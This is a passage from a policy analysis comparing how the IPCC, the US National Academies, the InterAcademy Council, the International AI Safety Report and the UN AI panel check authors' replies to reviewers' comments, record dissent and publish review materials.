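The guidance also gave authors "sole responsibility for the chapter text", so they had the final say in disagreements with review editors. It encouraged editors to tell the co-chairs about potentially contentious issues. A co-chair could put pressure on the authors, but this helped editors only if the co-chair agreed with them and was willing to risk a delay.

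### Evidence from practice

Review editors have more formal duties now than they did in 2010. The Sixth Assessment's guidance required them to attend two meetings and write three reports, while Annex 1 mentions only one report. It is much harder to find out whether they also changed more replies.

The review editors' interim reports should be the best evidence of which concerns they raised and whether the authors had acted on them by the next round. But these reports were internal and went only to the coordinating lead authors and the Technical Support Unit. Governments received the editors' final report, in which the editors commented on significant differences of scientific perspective and how the authors had reconciled them.

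In 2019 the review editors for the chapter on framing and context signed a certificate stating that the authors had answered all the issues. A delegate cannot learn from it how many replies the editors read, or whether they had to ask for any changes. Such certificates would be more informative if they also gave the number of replies the editors queried and the number the authors then changed, which would add only a line.

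The editors' workload has probably grown too. The Sixth Assessment drew about 2.3 times as many comments as the Fourth, but its physical science volume had two or three review editors per chapter, compared with the usual two under the older rules. If the number of chapters stayed about the same and the comments were spread evenly, each editor in a team of three still had about 50% more comments to read than an editor in the Fourth Assessment. Some editors may divide the comments between them, which saves time but means that only one person checks each reply.

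There is no known published count of how often review editors have sent a reply back or persuaded authors to change a passage. An outside researcher could get part of the answer by randomly sampling comments from the Fourth and Sixth Assessments and measuring how often authors rejected a comment without giving a reason, or promised a change and did not make it. If these lapses had become rarer, the IPCC's changes after 2010 would probably deserve some of the credit. But the study could not separate the effect of the editors' work from that of the authors' training or their knowledge that critics would read their replies.

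The IPCC still appoints review editors in its seventh cycle, beginning with the report on climate change and cities. It publishes drafts, comments and replies only after governments have accepted a report, so outsiders cannot yet check the replies these editors are overseeing.

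## Appointing someone to check that comments were answered

The IPCC's review editors check authors' replies to comments, but they cannot make authors give a reason, and the co-chairs who prepare a volume help choose its review editors. Anyone who wants a stronger check in an AI assessment has to decide who appoints the overseer, whom the overseer reports to, what the overseer can require of authors, and how much staff and time the overseer gets.

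A poor decision on one of these points can undo good decisions on the others. An overseer appointed by the Chair may be reluctant to criticise the Chair. An overseer with strong powers but only a weekend to check 4,000 comments will sign without reading them.

The InterAcademy Council's committee considered a review independent only if someone who is not writing the report selects the overseers, and the overseers report directly to that person or group. It described two ways for the IPCC to meet this standard. A small group of experts could report to a new Executive Committee, which the Council wanted the IPCC to create. But the IPCC's Chair and all the Working Group co-chairs would have sat on that committee with only three independent members, so the overseers would have reported problems to the people leading the assessment. Alternatively, the IPCC could engage an international scientific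 body to oversee the review. Science academies already review their own reports in a similar way.

### The US National Academies

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine publish reports by committees of volunteer experts. When the InterAcademy Council described their system in 2010, a Report Review Committee of about 30 academy members oversaw the reviews. Its staff came from outside the units that produced the reports, and it answered directly to the governing board of the National Research Council. Programme directors therefore had no authority over the people checking their reports.

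The committee still exists, and the National Academies' *Report Review Committee* page describes its job as monitoring the review process continuously. It is smaller now, with 16 members, including three co-chairs, and a staff of three. The work on each report falls to one or two review monitors, people outside the writing team who certify to the publishing body that the authors considered the review comments. The monitors are volunteers too. Under the current guidelines of the National Academies and the National Academies' *Principles and practices that guide our work*, a report goes through five steps:

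1. The authors all confirm that they are satisfied with the draft, and it goes to outside reviewers.
2. The authors receive the comments without the reviewers' names, consider them all and revise the draft.
3. The monitors read the authors' responses and decide whether the revised draft deals adequately with the comments. They can suggest more revisions or recommend the report for sign-off.
4. The Office of Peer Review, which is separate from the programme staff, decides whether to sign off.
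5. The National Academies release the report once all the authors have approved the revised draft. After sign-off, nobody may change anything except minor editorial errors.

Under the third and fifth steps, the authors cannot publish until the review is complete, and the monitors cannot publish a text that the authors reject. The IPCC has no similar mutual check for its chapters.

The fourth step is probably the weak point. The Office of Peer Review is part of the National Academies, which produce reports for paying sponsors, including the federal government, and sponsors want their reports on time. The National Academies also have a reputation to protect, which gives them a reason to review carefully, and their monitors are publicly named. One published report, for example, lists its five reviewers and the coordinator who oversaw the review, Susan Hanson of Clark University.

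Because the comments and drafts stay confidential even after publication, outsiders cannot find out how often a monitor has sent a draft back. The system is better designed than the IPCC's, but there is no public evidence that it catches more mistakes.

### How the InterAcademy Council reviewed its own report

The InterAcademy Council also had to have its 2010 critique of the IPCC reviewed. Under the Council's general rules, its two co-chairs appoint the reviewers, after consulting the board, and two review monitors. The authors must reply to the comments in writing, and the monitors judge the replies. When the monitors are satisfied, the co-chairs decide whether the report is ready. If the monitors and authors cannot agree on a point after several attempts, the co-chairs resolve it.

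If the invented sentence about cyberattacks on hospitals had appeared in a Council report, and the authors had replied only "Noted" to the reviewer who found the third study, the monitors would have sent the reply back. They could accept a reply explaining that the third study covered only eleven hospitals in one country, even if they would have worded the sentence differently. The Council asks reviewers whether the evidence and arguments are sound, not whether they agree with the findings, so a monitor has no reason to apply a stricter standard. If the authors refused to explain their response, the co-chairs could withhold the report.

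InterAcademy Council co-chairs Robbert Dijkgraaf and Lu Yongxiang chose 12 reviewers for the IPCC critique, each from a different country or territory. Two monitors, Kurt Lambeck, a geophysicist and past president of the Australian Academy of Science, and Ralph Cicerone, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, had to confirm that the review followed the Council's procedures and that the authors had carefully considered every comment. The board approved publication only after the review was satisfactorily completed.

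All this happened in August 2010, and the report was due on the 30th, so an independent check can fit into a month, at least for a report of about 100 pages with 12 reviewers. It is harder to judge whether a month was enough, because the Council kept the comments and the draft confidential. The Council claims in its rules that revisions after peer review "always improve a report considerably", but it gives no figures and is unlikely to say otherwise about its own reviews.

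The monitors were also less detached than the Council's test suggests. Both sat on the board that approved the report, and Goverdhan Mehta, one of the authors, attended that board as an observer. Four of the seven staff members who worked on the study came from the National Research Council, which serves the academy that Cicerone led. These ties don't show that the monitors were lenient. The Council passed its own test because the co-chairs who appointed the monitors weren't authors. An AI assessment could pass the same way and still choose monitors who know the writers well.

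### No overseer at the AI Safety Report

The UK government's 2024 rulebook for the AI Safety Report describes the roles of the Chair, the writers, the Senior Advisers, the Expert Advisory Panel and the Secretariat, but gives none of them the job of checking how reviewers' comments were handled. The Secretariat comes closest, since it must ensure that the report is "delivered to a high quality and on time". But it also advises the Chair on whom to recruit as writers, collates the panel's comments and coordinates the edits that follow. If a member of the Secretariat thought the writers had dismissed a good objection, they could raise it only with the Chair, who leads the writing and settles disputes.

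Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) noted in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that the UK had set these procedures unilaterally and given the Chair full editorial control. They considered this a limitation of the process, but thought such compromises inevitable in a new and urgent project. That argument was stronger in 2024, when the first version had to be ready within months, than it is now that the report has appeared in two full editions.

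In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues name 14 Secretariat staff, nine from the UK AI Security Institute and five from Mila. They also thank one person for help with quality control and citation formatting and another for copy-editing, but they list nobody as a monitor or review editor. The Chair may have asked a colleague to go through the comments informally, but according to the edition's account of the process, feedback is considered by the writers, chapter leads, lead writers and Chair, who all belong to the team under review.

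### The UN panel's internal checks

The UN panel has not created the role either, at least in the documents it had made public by July 2026. Its co-chairs briefed the General Assembly on 19 June, and Bengio explained how the panel worked, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatically generated transcript. The members divided into seven working groups, each with a volunteer facilitator who kept the group on schedule and circulated drafts but had no extra say. Members could read every group's drafts and attend any group's meetings.

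A smaller editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, met weekly to take urgent editorial decisions and make sure that nobody forgot a task. This group would be well placed to keep a log of outside comments and record which objections went unanswered. Its members are all authors, though, so they could not judge the answers independently. Bengio told the Assembly that the panel might set up a mechanism for consulting experts and stakeholders outside its membership. The panel would need this mechanism before it appointed a monitor, who would have nothing to check until outsiders had commented.

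The AI Policy Lab (2025), a research group at Umeå University that includes Tucker and Dignum, recommended in its submission to the UN that a Scientific Advisory Board provide oversight and peer review. The UN General Assembly did not include such a board in the resolution that founded the panel. The Secretary-General has a board with the same name, but it advises the UN's leadership on science in general. The UK government has described Bengio as a member of that board.

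The General Assembly left the working methods to the panel, so its members could probably appoint a monitor without a new resolution. They should choose someone from outside the UN agencies, several of which want a larger role in AI. Oweke reports that these agencies compete for mandates and money, and sometimes give advice that serves their own interests. The ban on UN employees as panel members could also apply to the monitor. The monitor could attach a page to the annual report on whether the members had answered their critics. Governments would receive it with the report at the Global Dialogue, too late to press for changes.

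The panel may also publish short thematic briefs between annual reports, and Oweke notes that these get less scrutiny. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested releasing each brief as a public draft once a working group approved it, then finalizing it after the group had consulted the panel's committee of experts. This would be fast, and outsiders could object before the text became final, but the experts consulted would be colleagues of the working group. A single monitor could read every reply to comments on a ten-page brief in a day.

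### Should the authors keep the final word?

Writers have good reasons to resist an overseer who can change their text. One is that several small changes would leave a report that contradicts itself. Suppose an overseer inserted "reported" into the sentence about cyberattacks on hospitals. The same claim might also appear in the executive summary, the section on criminal uses of AI and a chart, and the overseer, unlike the writers, probably wouldn't know where.

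It would also be less clear who was responsible for the text. If the overseer dictated a sentence that turned out to be wrong, the writers could fairly say that it wasn't theirs, and the overseer could reply that he had only been correcting them. The Chair of the AI Safety Report could hardly accept ultimate responsibility for text that somebody else had chosen.

The most serious reason is pressure from governments and companies. Maria Ressa, the UN panel's other co-chair, told the General Assembly that the members had felt the pull of governments and of a field that industry largely funds. A ministry that wants a finding softened must now persuade a whole panel or writing team. If one overseer controlled the wording, the ministry would only have to persuade that person, or get someone appointed who already agreed. Pouget and colleagues warn that political interests can dilute findings when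 policymakers take part in drafting, especially where the evidence is uncertain. They mention accusations that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions to reach a compromise.

But a monitor can be useful without controlling the wording. They could send back a reply that gives no reason, misses the point or gets a fact wrong, and still leave the writers free to keep their sentence. In the hospital example, the monitor would send back a reply claiming that the third study covered eleven hospitals if it actually covered 1,100. If it did cover eleven, the writers might think that too few to matter and the monitor might disagree, but the writers should decide because this is a judgement about evidence.

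The line between a bad reason and an unconvincing one will not always be this clear. Suppose the writers reject a study because its authors work for an AI company. The monitor may think this is a poor reason, since anyone can check the study's public data. He could fairly ask what is wrong with the data, but if the writers answer that the company chose which hospitals to include, he should not press further. Without a limit on how often he can return a reply, a monitor who is never satisfied could force a change by delaying publication. Two returns per comment seems enough. If the reply were still inadequate after the second, the monitor would record that, and the writers could publish.

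This is weaker than the National Academies' rule, under which a report cannot appear until its review is complete. The stronger rule suits an organisation that can delay a report by a few months. The 2026 AI Safety Report was on the programme of a summit in India, and a monitor who could stop it in January would have faced great pressure to give way. If the monitor could only publish an unfavourable sentence, doing so might be easier, because the summit would go ahead anyway.

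Leaving writers the final word also does little against pressure from inside the team. According to Oweke, four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies. These members may be scrupulous, but a rule that stops outsiders from changing the text does not stop employers from influencing it through them. Requiring written explanations for decisions would help somewhat, because a colleague or monitor could then ask why the panel rejected a well-documented criticism of those companies.

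A requirement to answer comments could still favour companies. A large developer can send hundreds of comments, each with a citation, and tired writers may soften a sentence because accepting a comment takes less time than explaining why it is wrong. A monitor who reads only rejected comments would miss this. The monitor should also read a sample of accepted comments, especially those where a company asked for a milder description of its own product, and check that the evidence justified the change.

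### Three ways to fill the post

An AI report with about 30 writers could appoint a review editor for each chapter, choose one or two monitors for the whole text, or ask an outside academy to run the check. All three options depend on written replies to the comments. For the AI Safety Report, writing those replies would take about 284 hours before any checking, assuming 4,200 comments as earlier.

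The table gives rough costs for that number of comments, divided in the same proportions as in the Asia chapter, which gives about 80 major issues, 2,430 other substantive comments and 1,690 editorial ones that need no reply. The costs are based on an overseer spending half an hour on each major issue and three minutes on each of the other replies, and sending back one reply in ten, which takes a writer 15 minutes to fix.

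| Option | Replies checked | Overseers' hours | Writers' extra hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review editor for each of three chapters | All 2,510 | 162 | 63 |
| Two monitors, who both read the major issues and each sample 200 other replies | 480 | 100 | 12 |
| An academy, with the same two monitors and one staff member for three months | All 2,510, most of them by the staff member | 580 | 63 |

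None of these would be a heavy burden on the writers. Even 63 hours is about two hours for each of the 33 people who wrote the 2026 edition. The schedule is a tighter constraint. The overseers might need a week to read, the writers a week to correct their replies, and the overseers another few days to look again. That is roughly three weeks, about a tenth of the seven months that the writers probably had for drafting, review and revision. The writers could shorten this by sending finished replies in batches instead of waiting for the last one.

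Review editors would know their chapters well and check every reply, but the chapters in an AI report are too broad for one editor to judge replies on every subject. The 2026 edition has only three chapters, and the one on risks runs from biological weapons to the labour market in 52 pages. Appointing an editor for each of the report's 16 sections would solve this, but it would be hard to find 16 qualified people in a small field who had no ties to the writers and had not already agreed to review the draft.

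Editors who also advise the writers, as the IPCC's do, can end up judging their own advice. If an editor suggests a sentence and a reviewer later criticizes it, the editor is no longer neutral in judging the reply. The executive summary also needs its own editor, or it could go unchecked like the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers.

Monitors can follow a claim through the whole report, including its summary, without deep expertise in AI. A statistician or former journal editor could tell whether a reply addresses the comment. But two monitors would leave about 2,000 replies unread. A sample of 400 should show whether bad replies are common, but any particular comment outside the list of major issues would have only about a one in six chance of being included. The sample could easily have missed David Saltz's remark about the Himalayan glaciers, which looks like a quibble.

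If the writers draw up the list of major issues, they decide which of their replies the monitors will read, so the monitors should compile it themselves from the original comments. At half a minute per comment, this would add perhaps 35 hours each to the time given in the table. The InterAcademy Council's monitors had a much easier task because they had comments from only 12 reviewers to check between them, while the 2026 AI report had about 175 reviewers.

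Prominent people are often too busy to read 280 replies, though they are also tempting to appoint as monitors because their names reassure readers. A monitor who relied on a summary from the Secretariat would add little beyond that reassurance.

**An outside academy** could supply monitors whom neither the Chair nor a participating government chose, and staff who don't work for the Secretariat. The staff could check every reply for obvious failures, such as a missing reason or a promised change that the writers never made. This is the most expensive option, though it should cost far less than the $950,000 contract for the InterAcademy Council's review of the IPCC, which was a complete study with its own authors and meetings.

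An academy may also want to do more than check that comments were answered. The National Academies regard their committees' reports as their own products, and may carry out further institutional review of matters such as titles, summaries and legal questions. An academy that put its name on an AI report could reasonably ask for the same control, and the writers would then face demands that no reviewer had made. The agreement should limit the academy to checking the replies and let it certify the review without endorsing the report.

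A suitable academy would also be hard to find. The Royal Society and the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences both reviewed the 2026 draft, so they would be checking replies to their own comments. British and Canadian academies are close to the two institutions that staff the Secretariat. American academies work largely for a government that is not listed as having a nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel. Pouget and colleagues assessed three possible international hosts for a report on advanced AI, and their assessments also apply to an overseer. They thought the network of national AI safety institutes faced an uncertain future. That network also includes the British institute that helps run the present report. They judged that the OECD had done similar work well but had a restricted membership, and that the International Science Council, a federation of scientific organisations, was less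 geopolitically contentious but had weaker funding.

For the AI Safety Report, the best arrangement would probably combine the second and third options. The International Science Council or a similar body could name two monitors and lend them one member of staff, without running the rest of the review. Governments could pay into a common fund before drafting begins, so that none of them could withdraw its money over a particular reply. The Expert Advisory Panel should not choose the monitors, because its members are reviewers and would be choosing who judges the replies to their own comments. The UN panel and the AI Safety Report could not monitor each other either, since Bengio leads both.

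The monitors should start before the writers send out early drafts. Most reviewers of the AI report see the text only once, so a monitor may be the only outsider who can check whether the consolidated draft kept a correction that a specialist suggested in the first step. For a report due in February, that means appointing the monitors by the previous summer.

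## Recording disagreement that survives review

A monitor can make writers explain why they rejected an objection, but the objector may still think they are wrong. The writers then have to decide how much of the disagreement to show. They can describe it in the text, state lower confidence in the finding, or print a dissent note, which is a footnote or appendix giving a named participant's disagreement. They can also rely on a general disclaimer that contributors do not agree with everything in the report.

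### Describing the disagreement in the text

Under Appendix A, the IPCC asks lead authors to identify differing views that have significant scientific or technical support, together with the arguments for them. Lead authors must also record any view they consider scientifically valid but cannot reconcile with the consensus. If significant differences of scientific opinion remain at the end, review editors must ensure that an annex to the report describes them.

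A minority view qualifies for a chapter because of the evidence for it, regardless of who holds it, so a government cannot add one just by asking. But the lead authors decide which views are valid, and they are often the ones the minority disagrees with.

The UK government's 2024 rulebook for the AI Safety Report has a similar rule. Under paragraph 8, writers should state where experts agree and acknowledge "where and why" they disagree. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) did both for the largest risks. According to its executive summary, some experts thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or likely. The summary also attributed many disputes about risk to different expectations of what society will do to limit it. This is useful to a minister because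 experts who disagree about risk for that reason may still agree about the technology.

The 2026 summary is less clear on this point. Bengio and colleagues write that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, and they give possible causes for a slowdown and for an acceleration. But the passage does not show whether experts are divided into camps or all find the question equally hard.

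### Lowering the stated confidence

IPCC authors attach standard terms such as "high confidence" to their findings. The confidence level depends mainly on the strength of the evidence and how far the literature agrees, so a dispute among researchers should lower it. Separate terms express probability. "Likely", for example, means a chance of at least 66 per cent.

Recording disagreement with a calibrated uncertainty term takes only a word or two, which matters in a short summary, but it doesn't tell readers what the dispute is about. The terms can also make a sentence unreadable. In a lecture, IPCC chair Jim Skea gave an example of their "over-enthusiastic use" from the Synthesis Report of the Fifth Assessment, which compared countries' pledges with emission paths that were "at least about as likely as not" to keep warming below 2°C (Skea (2025), in *Aspiring to consensus*).

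### Dissent by governments at the IPCC

In plenary session, government delegates follow a separate rule, Principle 10 of the IPCC's governing principles (IPCC, 2013), which requires them to use their best endeavours to reach consensus on a report. If they decide consensus is impossible, they must explain the differing views and, if anyone asks, record them. Scientific disagreements go in the document, and disagreements about policy or procedure go in the report of the session.

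The rule implies that a report can go ahead without unanimity, so in principle a single government can delay a sentence in the Summary for Policymakers but cannot keep it out permanently. Delegates still have a reason to seek unanimity, because a summary that every government has approved is harder for any of them to disown.

Skea gives two examples from the 2007 summary on cutting emissions. One is the claim that nuclear power could supply 18 per cent of the world's electricity in 2030 at certain carbon prices, although safety, weapons proliferation and waste remained constraints. The footnote reads "Austria could not agree with this statement." Austria has long opposed nuclear power, so readers can guess the reason, but the footnote contains no argument or evidence for them to check.

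The other footnote is more useful. Tuvalu questioned a reference to the "low costs" of using forests to limit climate change, and cited the page where the underlying volume states that costs rise significantly once they include the value of other uses of the land. A reader can look up the page and judge whether "low costs" is misleading. The summary had left out this qualification from the chapter behind it, and the delegates could probably have added it in a few words.

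Delegates also use footnotes to get out of a dispute without naming anyone. Skea's heading for these is "Beam me out of here". One footnote in the Sixth Assessment defines "unabated" fossil fuels as those used without substantially cutting their emissions, for example by capturing 90 per cent or more of a power plant's carbon dioxide. The definition helps readers, but they would not guess that delegates also used it to get out of a dispute.

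Some governments object to a whole report. When the IPCC completed its special report on 1.5°C of warming in 2018, Saudi Arabia stated its "substantial disagreement" with references to countries' climate pledges, which it considered outside the report's mandate, and wanted the sections containing them left out. The United States stated that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings. It also noted that authors had substantially revised parts of the report after the second draft, sometimes using new literature, without another full review. That criticism was fair, but under Principle 10 an objection about procedure belongs in the report of the session, which few readers of the assessment will open.

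### Ireland's two notes

Paragraph 33 of the UK government's rulebook gives only the nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel a right to dissent. They see a near-final version of the AI Safety Report, and those who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. The rule sets no maximum length for these notes and does not require evidence. It also does not specify who writes the note or whether the report's writers can reply to it.

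The May 2024 interim edition has a "Differing views" page just before the glossary, with two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. In one, he objected that the tone was excessively negative. He argued that readers might conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which could weaken the report's effect on policymakers. In the other, he asked for future editions to cover the effects of generative AI on information, education and democracy, and the use of human rights assessments before AI systems are developed and deployed. He considered the omission of these assessments significant.

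The other 31 nominees, including those of the United States and China, recorded no objections, but they did not necessarily agree with the text. Bengio and his contributors wrote in the conclusion that they continued to disagree on "several questions, minor and major". The notes do not identify any of those questions, since Seoighe objected to the report's tone and coverage and not to a particular finding. Other nominees may have thought the text described their disagreements fairly, had too little time, or preferred not to have their country named.

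The full edition of January 2025 has no known dissent note, and the 2026 edition lists no section for differing views in its contents. Someone may still have dissented in a footnote, which the 2024 rule also allows. Nominees may not have known whether they could still dissent, since it is doubtful that the 2024 rules still applied. But the UK government's web page, updated in July 2025, still stated that dissenting views could be noted. The Secretariat could end the uncertainty by printing one line in each edition, such as "We offered all panel members a dissent note, and none asked for one."

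### The UN panel's "broad consensus"

The UN panel relies on a disclaimer in its preliminary report that the text represents a broad consensus and that no member is expected to endorse every point. Members also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings ("unilateral" is presumably a slip for "unanimous"). The report does not state how many of the 40 members must agree for the panel to call something a consensus.

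Tucker and colleagues, the Umeå University researchers who criticised the panel's independence in July 2026, called this a "smoothed broad consensus". They pointed out that the panel's mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreements. They argued that forty experts from different disciplines and regions will disagree, and that the panel is valuable because it can make contested points visible. They asked the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and its procedure for minority positions. On contested questions, they want it to present competing views with the basis for each, and to use calibrated terms for confidence, as the IPCC does. One of the five critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

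The panel wrote only that it did not expect full endorsement. Its critics slightly overstate their case by quoting it as writing that "no member endorses every point", which would mean that all 40 had objections. The panel also set some conflicting evidence side by side. It reports that employment of young American workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect, and it attributes the difference to the two countries' institutions.

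But this is a conflict between studies, and readers do not learn whether any member doubted the explanation. An economist on the panel might think the studies differ because they used different data or covered different years, and the disclaimer would be the only trace of that opinion.

Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's use of a study that found the length of certain software tasks AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. They consider such forecasts too dependent on evidence from AI developers and people close to them, a weakness the panel warns about in safety testing. The panel makes its forecast conditional, writing that if the trend continues, agents will soon complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. It does not say whether any members expect the trend to stop.

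It is unclear whether the panel has replied to these criticisms. It could answer the question about the threshold with a single number.

### One forecast, written up four ways

Suppose a draft AI assessment contains the sentence "AI agents will probably complete month-long software projects within two years." The writers assume that agents can already complete tasks that take a skilled programmer 16 hours, and that the length of task they can complete doubles every four to seven months. A working month is about 160 hours, ten times as long, so reaching it would take about 3.3 doublings, or 13 to 23 months.

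One contributor disagrees, arguing that the trend comes from self-contained tasks that software can mark, while month-long projects involve colleagues, vague instructions and mistakes that come to light weeks later. She expects agents to need at least ten years. The writers consider her argument and still think two years is more likely. The table shows what they could print.

| Method | Printed text |
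|---|---|
| Description in the text | "If the trend continues, AI agents will complete month-long software projects in one to two years. Some researchers expect this to take ten years or more, because the trend comes from self-contained tasks that software can mark. Tests on longer projects with real clients would help to settle the question." |
| Lower confidence | "AI agents will complete month-long software projects within two years (low confidence)." |
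| Dissent note | The original sentence, with a footnote: "Dr A. disagrees. She expects at least ten years, because the trend comes from self-contained tasks." |
| General disclaimer | The original sentence, and on an opening page: "Contributors do not necessarily agree with every statement." |

An official in a labour ministry might have to decide whether to start retraining programmers now or wait. From the description, she learns that the answer depends on the kind of work her country's programmers do, which she can find out. She also learns which new test results should change her mind. She doesn't learn how many experts hold each view, though the writers could add that if they knew.

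A reader who sees "low confidence" on a forecast that something will change in two years learns not to plan around that date. But she cannot tell what the doubt is about, or whether the change is more likely to come sooner or later than forecast. She might also read the phrase as "unlikely", when the writers meant that the evidence is thin or disputed.

The dissent note gives her a reason for doubt and the name of someone she could call. But "probably" is still in the main text, and she cannot tell whether the other contributors rejected Dr A.'s argument or never considered it. The disclaimer doesn't help her, because its wording would be the same if everyone agreed about the forecast and disagreed only about copyright.

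The description is the best of the four but also the longest. Writers could not treat every sentence this way in a summary of a few pages, so they should keep it for disputes that could change a policy decision. A dissent note is most useful when the writers have left out a view or, in its holder's opinion, described it unfairly.

### How dissent notes can go wrong

Nominees could use their right to a note as a bargaining tool. They can use paragraph 33 while the text is only near-final, so one of them could offer to drop a note in return for a milder sentence. The Chair has to seek agreement among the nominees, and he would probably prefer to launch the report without a page of objections. Some of these trades would improve the text, as a change to the sentence about forests would have done, but others would soften a sound finding to please somebody with no evidence against it. The Secretariat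 could prevent most of these trades by closing the text to everything except factual corrections before it invites notes.

Writers can also misuse dissent notes by offering one instead of correcting a mistake. If the IPCC had given David Saltz a dissent note in its Asia chapter, the contradictory glacier figures would have stayed in the text with his name underneath. A monitor should therefore never accept a note in place of the written reply.

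Another danger is false balance. If fifty studies support a finding and one nominee disputes it in a footnote, a hurried reader sees one statement for and one against. The IPCC guards against this in its short Technical Papers by allowing a footnote on differing views from the final government review only if the paper does not otherwise reflect them adequately. Its Bureau decides whether the footnote is necessary.

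An AI report needs a less strict filter for dissenting notes, because a Chair who could refuse them could also suppress criticism. Dissenters could be asked for a reason or a source and limited to 100 words, and the writers could add a sentence in reply. If a nominee gave no reason, the Secretariat could print the objection and say so.

A note cannot delete a sentence, so it is much weaker than the line-by-line approval that IPCC governments have. It can still act as an indirect veto. If six governments that use AI for surveillance each attached a note to a finding about surveillance, officials elsewhere might conclude that scientists were divided. A Chair who expected a diplomatic row at a summit might drop the finding before anyone wrote a note.

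Readers need to know whether a note is a scientific or political objection, and who is making it. The interim edition attributes both of its notes to "Ciarán Seoighe (Ireland)", so it is unclear whether Seoighe or the Irish government found the tone too negative. The Secretariat could ask nominees to say whom they speak for. It could then print objections to the evidence beside the sentence they dispute and put those about policy or mandate in an appendix, much as Principle 10 separates them.

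### Who should have the right to dissent

Paragraph 33 leaves out the writers and the Senior Advisers, who have the best claim to a note. They know the evidence, and their names appear in the report whether or not they agree with it. The Senior Advisers to the 2026 edition include Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology whose effects will spread slowly. It would be surprising if both agreed with everything the report says about loss of control. The general disclaimer protects them from blame for statements they reject, but gives them no way to tell readers which statements those are.

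Extending the right to them would take up little space. The 2026 edition had 33 writers, 24 Senior Advisers and 32 countries and organisations with nominees. Even if all 89 people used their full 100 words, the notes would fill about 20 pages. Judging by the interim edition, which had two notes from 32 nominees, they would fill less than one page.

Companies and civil society groups should not have the same right to add footnotes. A developer could use a footnote under a finding about its own product as an advertisement, and a campaign group could use one to publicise its cause. Their objections belong in the response table, beside the writers' answers. The same applies to volunteers who register as reviewers, since there could be thousands of them.

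On the UN panel, the members are the authors, so each of the 40 should be able to sign a note. Some may be afraid to if the finding concerns their own government or employer, and others may be pressured to sign one they don't believe in. To help with both problems, the panel could also poll its members on each main finding and publish the totals without names. For example, it might report that 31 members agreed, five disagreed and four did not feel qualified to judge. If the panel set its threshold for consensus at 30, the finding would pass, but readers would still know that five members disagreed.

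Such a poll would not represent the whole field, because the General Assembly chose members partly for regional balance, and an education expert's vote is weak evidence about biological weapons. Letting members abstain would reduce that problem. The panel would also have to explain the five members' reasons in the text, since a number alone would not help policymakers judge who is right.

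## Publishing comments and responses

A dissent note records one person's remaining objection. Reviewers' other arguments, including those they won, appear only in the comments and replies. The organisers of an assessment must decide whether to publish these comments and replies.

### What the IPCC releases

The IPCC keeps its drafts private while the authors are working on them. Registered reviewers receive them on condition that they do not cite, quote or distribute them. The IPCC explains that a draft may not yet meet its standards of quality and accuracy. Down To Earth's *The report will be published on April 4 following rigorous review* (2022) gives another reason, which is that authors need space to test ideas without outside pressure. When the final report comes out, the IPCC publishes the first and second drafts, all the reviewers' comments on them and the authors' replies.

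This material used to be harder for critics to see. Under an earlier version of Appendix A, reproduced by the National Academies Press, reviewers could ask to see each other's comments during the review, and the IPCC later kept the comments in an "open archive" at a location its secretariat chose. According to Edwards in *Peer Review*, the IPCC has put the drafts, comments and replies on its website since the Fourth Assessment in 2007.

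The IPCC's *Drafts and Review Materials* page for the Sixth Assessment's volume on cutting emissions has a file of comments and replies for each of the 17 chapters in both review rounds. It also has replies, which the IPCC had not promised, to comments on the final draft of the summary, and a list of "tricklebacks", the changes authors made to chapters to match the approved summary. According to the page, only the approved report may be cited as the result of the assessment.

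The InterAcademy Council needed the IPCC's stored comments and notes to trace how the Himalayan glacier error survived review. Other researchers have found patterns that appear only across many replies. Edwards cites a study by Hansson and colleagues of the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming. Many reviewers were uneasy that the draft treated bioenergy with carbon capture (burning plants for energy and burying the carbon dioxide) as workable on a huge scale. Authors deflected some of this criticism by replying that the IPCC may not prescribe policy. Edwards thinks the final report was still misleading on this point, and admits that he sometimes used the same deflection.

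The prospect of publication probably also makes authors more thorough. According to Edwards, near the end of the Sixth Assessment, support staff went back through both rounds of review and made chapter teams answer every comment they had missed or put off.

But the release comes too late to help reviewers. A reviewer whose objection to the first draft of the cities report was rejected for a bad reason will probably not learn the reason until about 15 months after that round closed, when the text is final. Reviewers of an AI report could receive the replies to their own comments before publication, regardless of what is later made public.

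### Inside one comment file

Chapter 3 of the IPCC's volume on cutting emissions assesses possible paths to the world's long-term climate goals. Its *First Order Draft Review Comments and Responses* is a table with ten columns. The first gives the comment's number, and the next four give the page and line where the relevant passage starts and ends. The other five give the comment, the reply, and the reviewer's name, affiliation and country. There is no column for the new wording or for the author who wrote the reply.

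One reviewer, Sandrine Selosse of MINES ParisTech, complained that the chapter's scenarios left out carbon capture. The authors replied, "Rejected. Several scenarios analyzed in the chapter include carbon capture and storage." Anyone can check this reply against the chapter.

Dennis van Berkel of Urgenda, a Dutch climate group, called it illogical that the draft described some paths as keeping warming "below 2°C" when they had a 50 per cent chance of exceeding it. He cited the decisions of climate summits and the IPCC's own earlier reports over six rows of comments. The authors answered each row with "Taken into account. Text will be revised." Readers can't tell from this whether the authors agreed with him. They have to check the second draft, which they can do only because the IPCC publishes its drafts too.

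Vague replies are much more common at the start of the file. Of the 28 comments on its first two pages, all about the chapter as a whole, the authors marked 18 "Taken into account" and rejected one. In the IPCC's *Second Order Draft Review Comments and Responses* for the same chapter, a scientist called some of the dates for reaching net-zero emissions "just outright dangerous to present to policy makers". The authors noted the comment and wrote that they had substantially revised the text in response to reviewers, a reply that would fit almost any comment. The first chapter's file includes a comment that consists of a smiley face, to which the authors replied "Noted".

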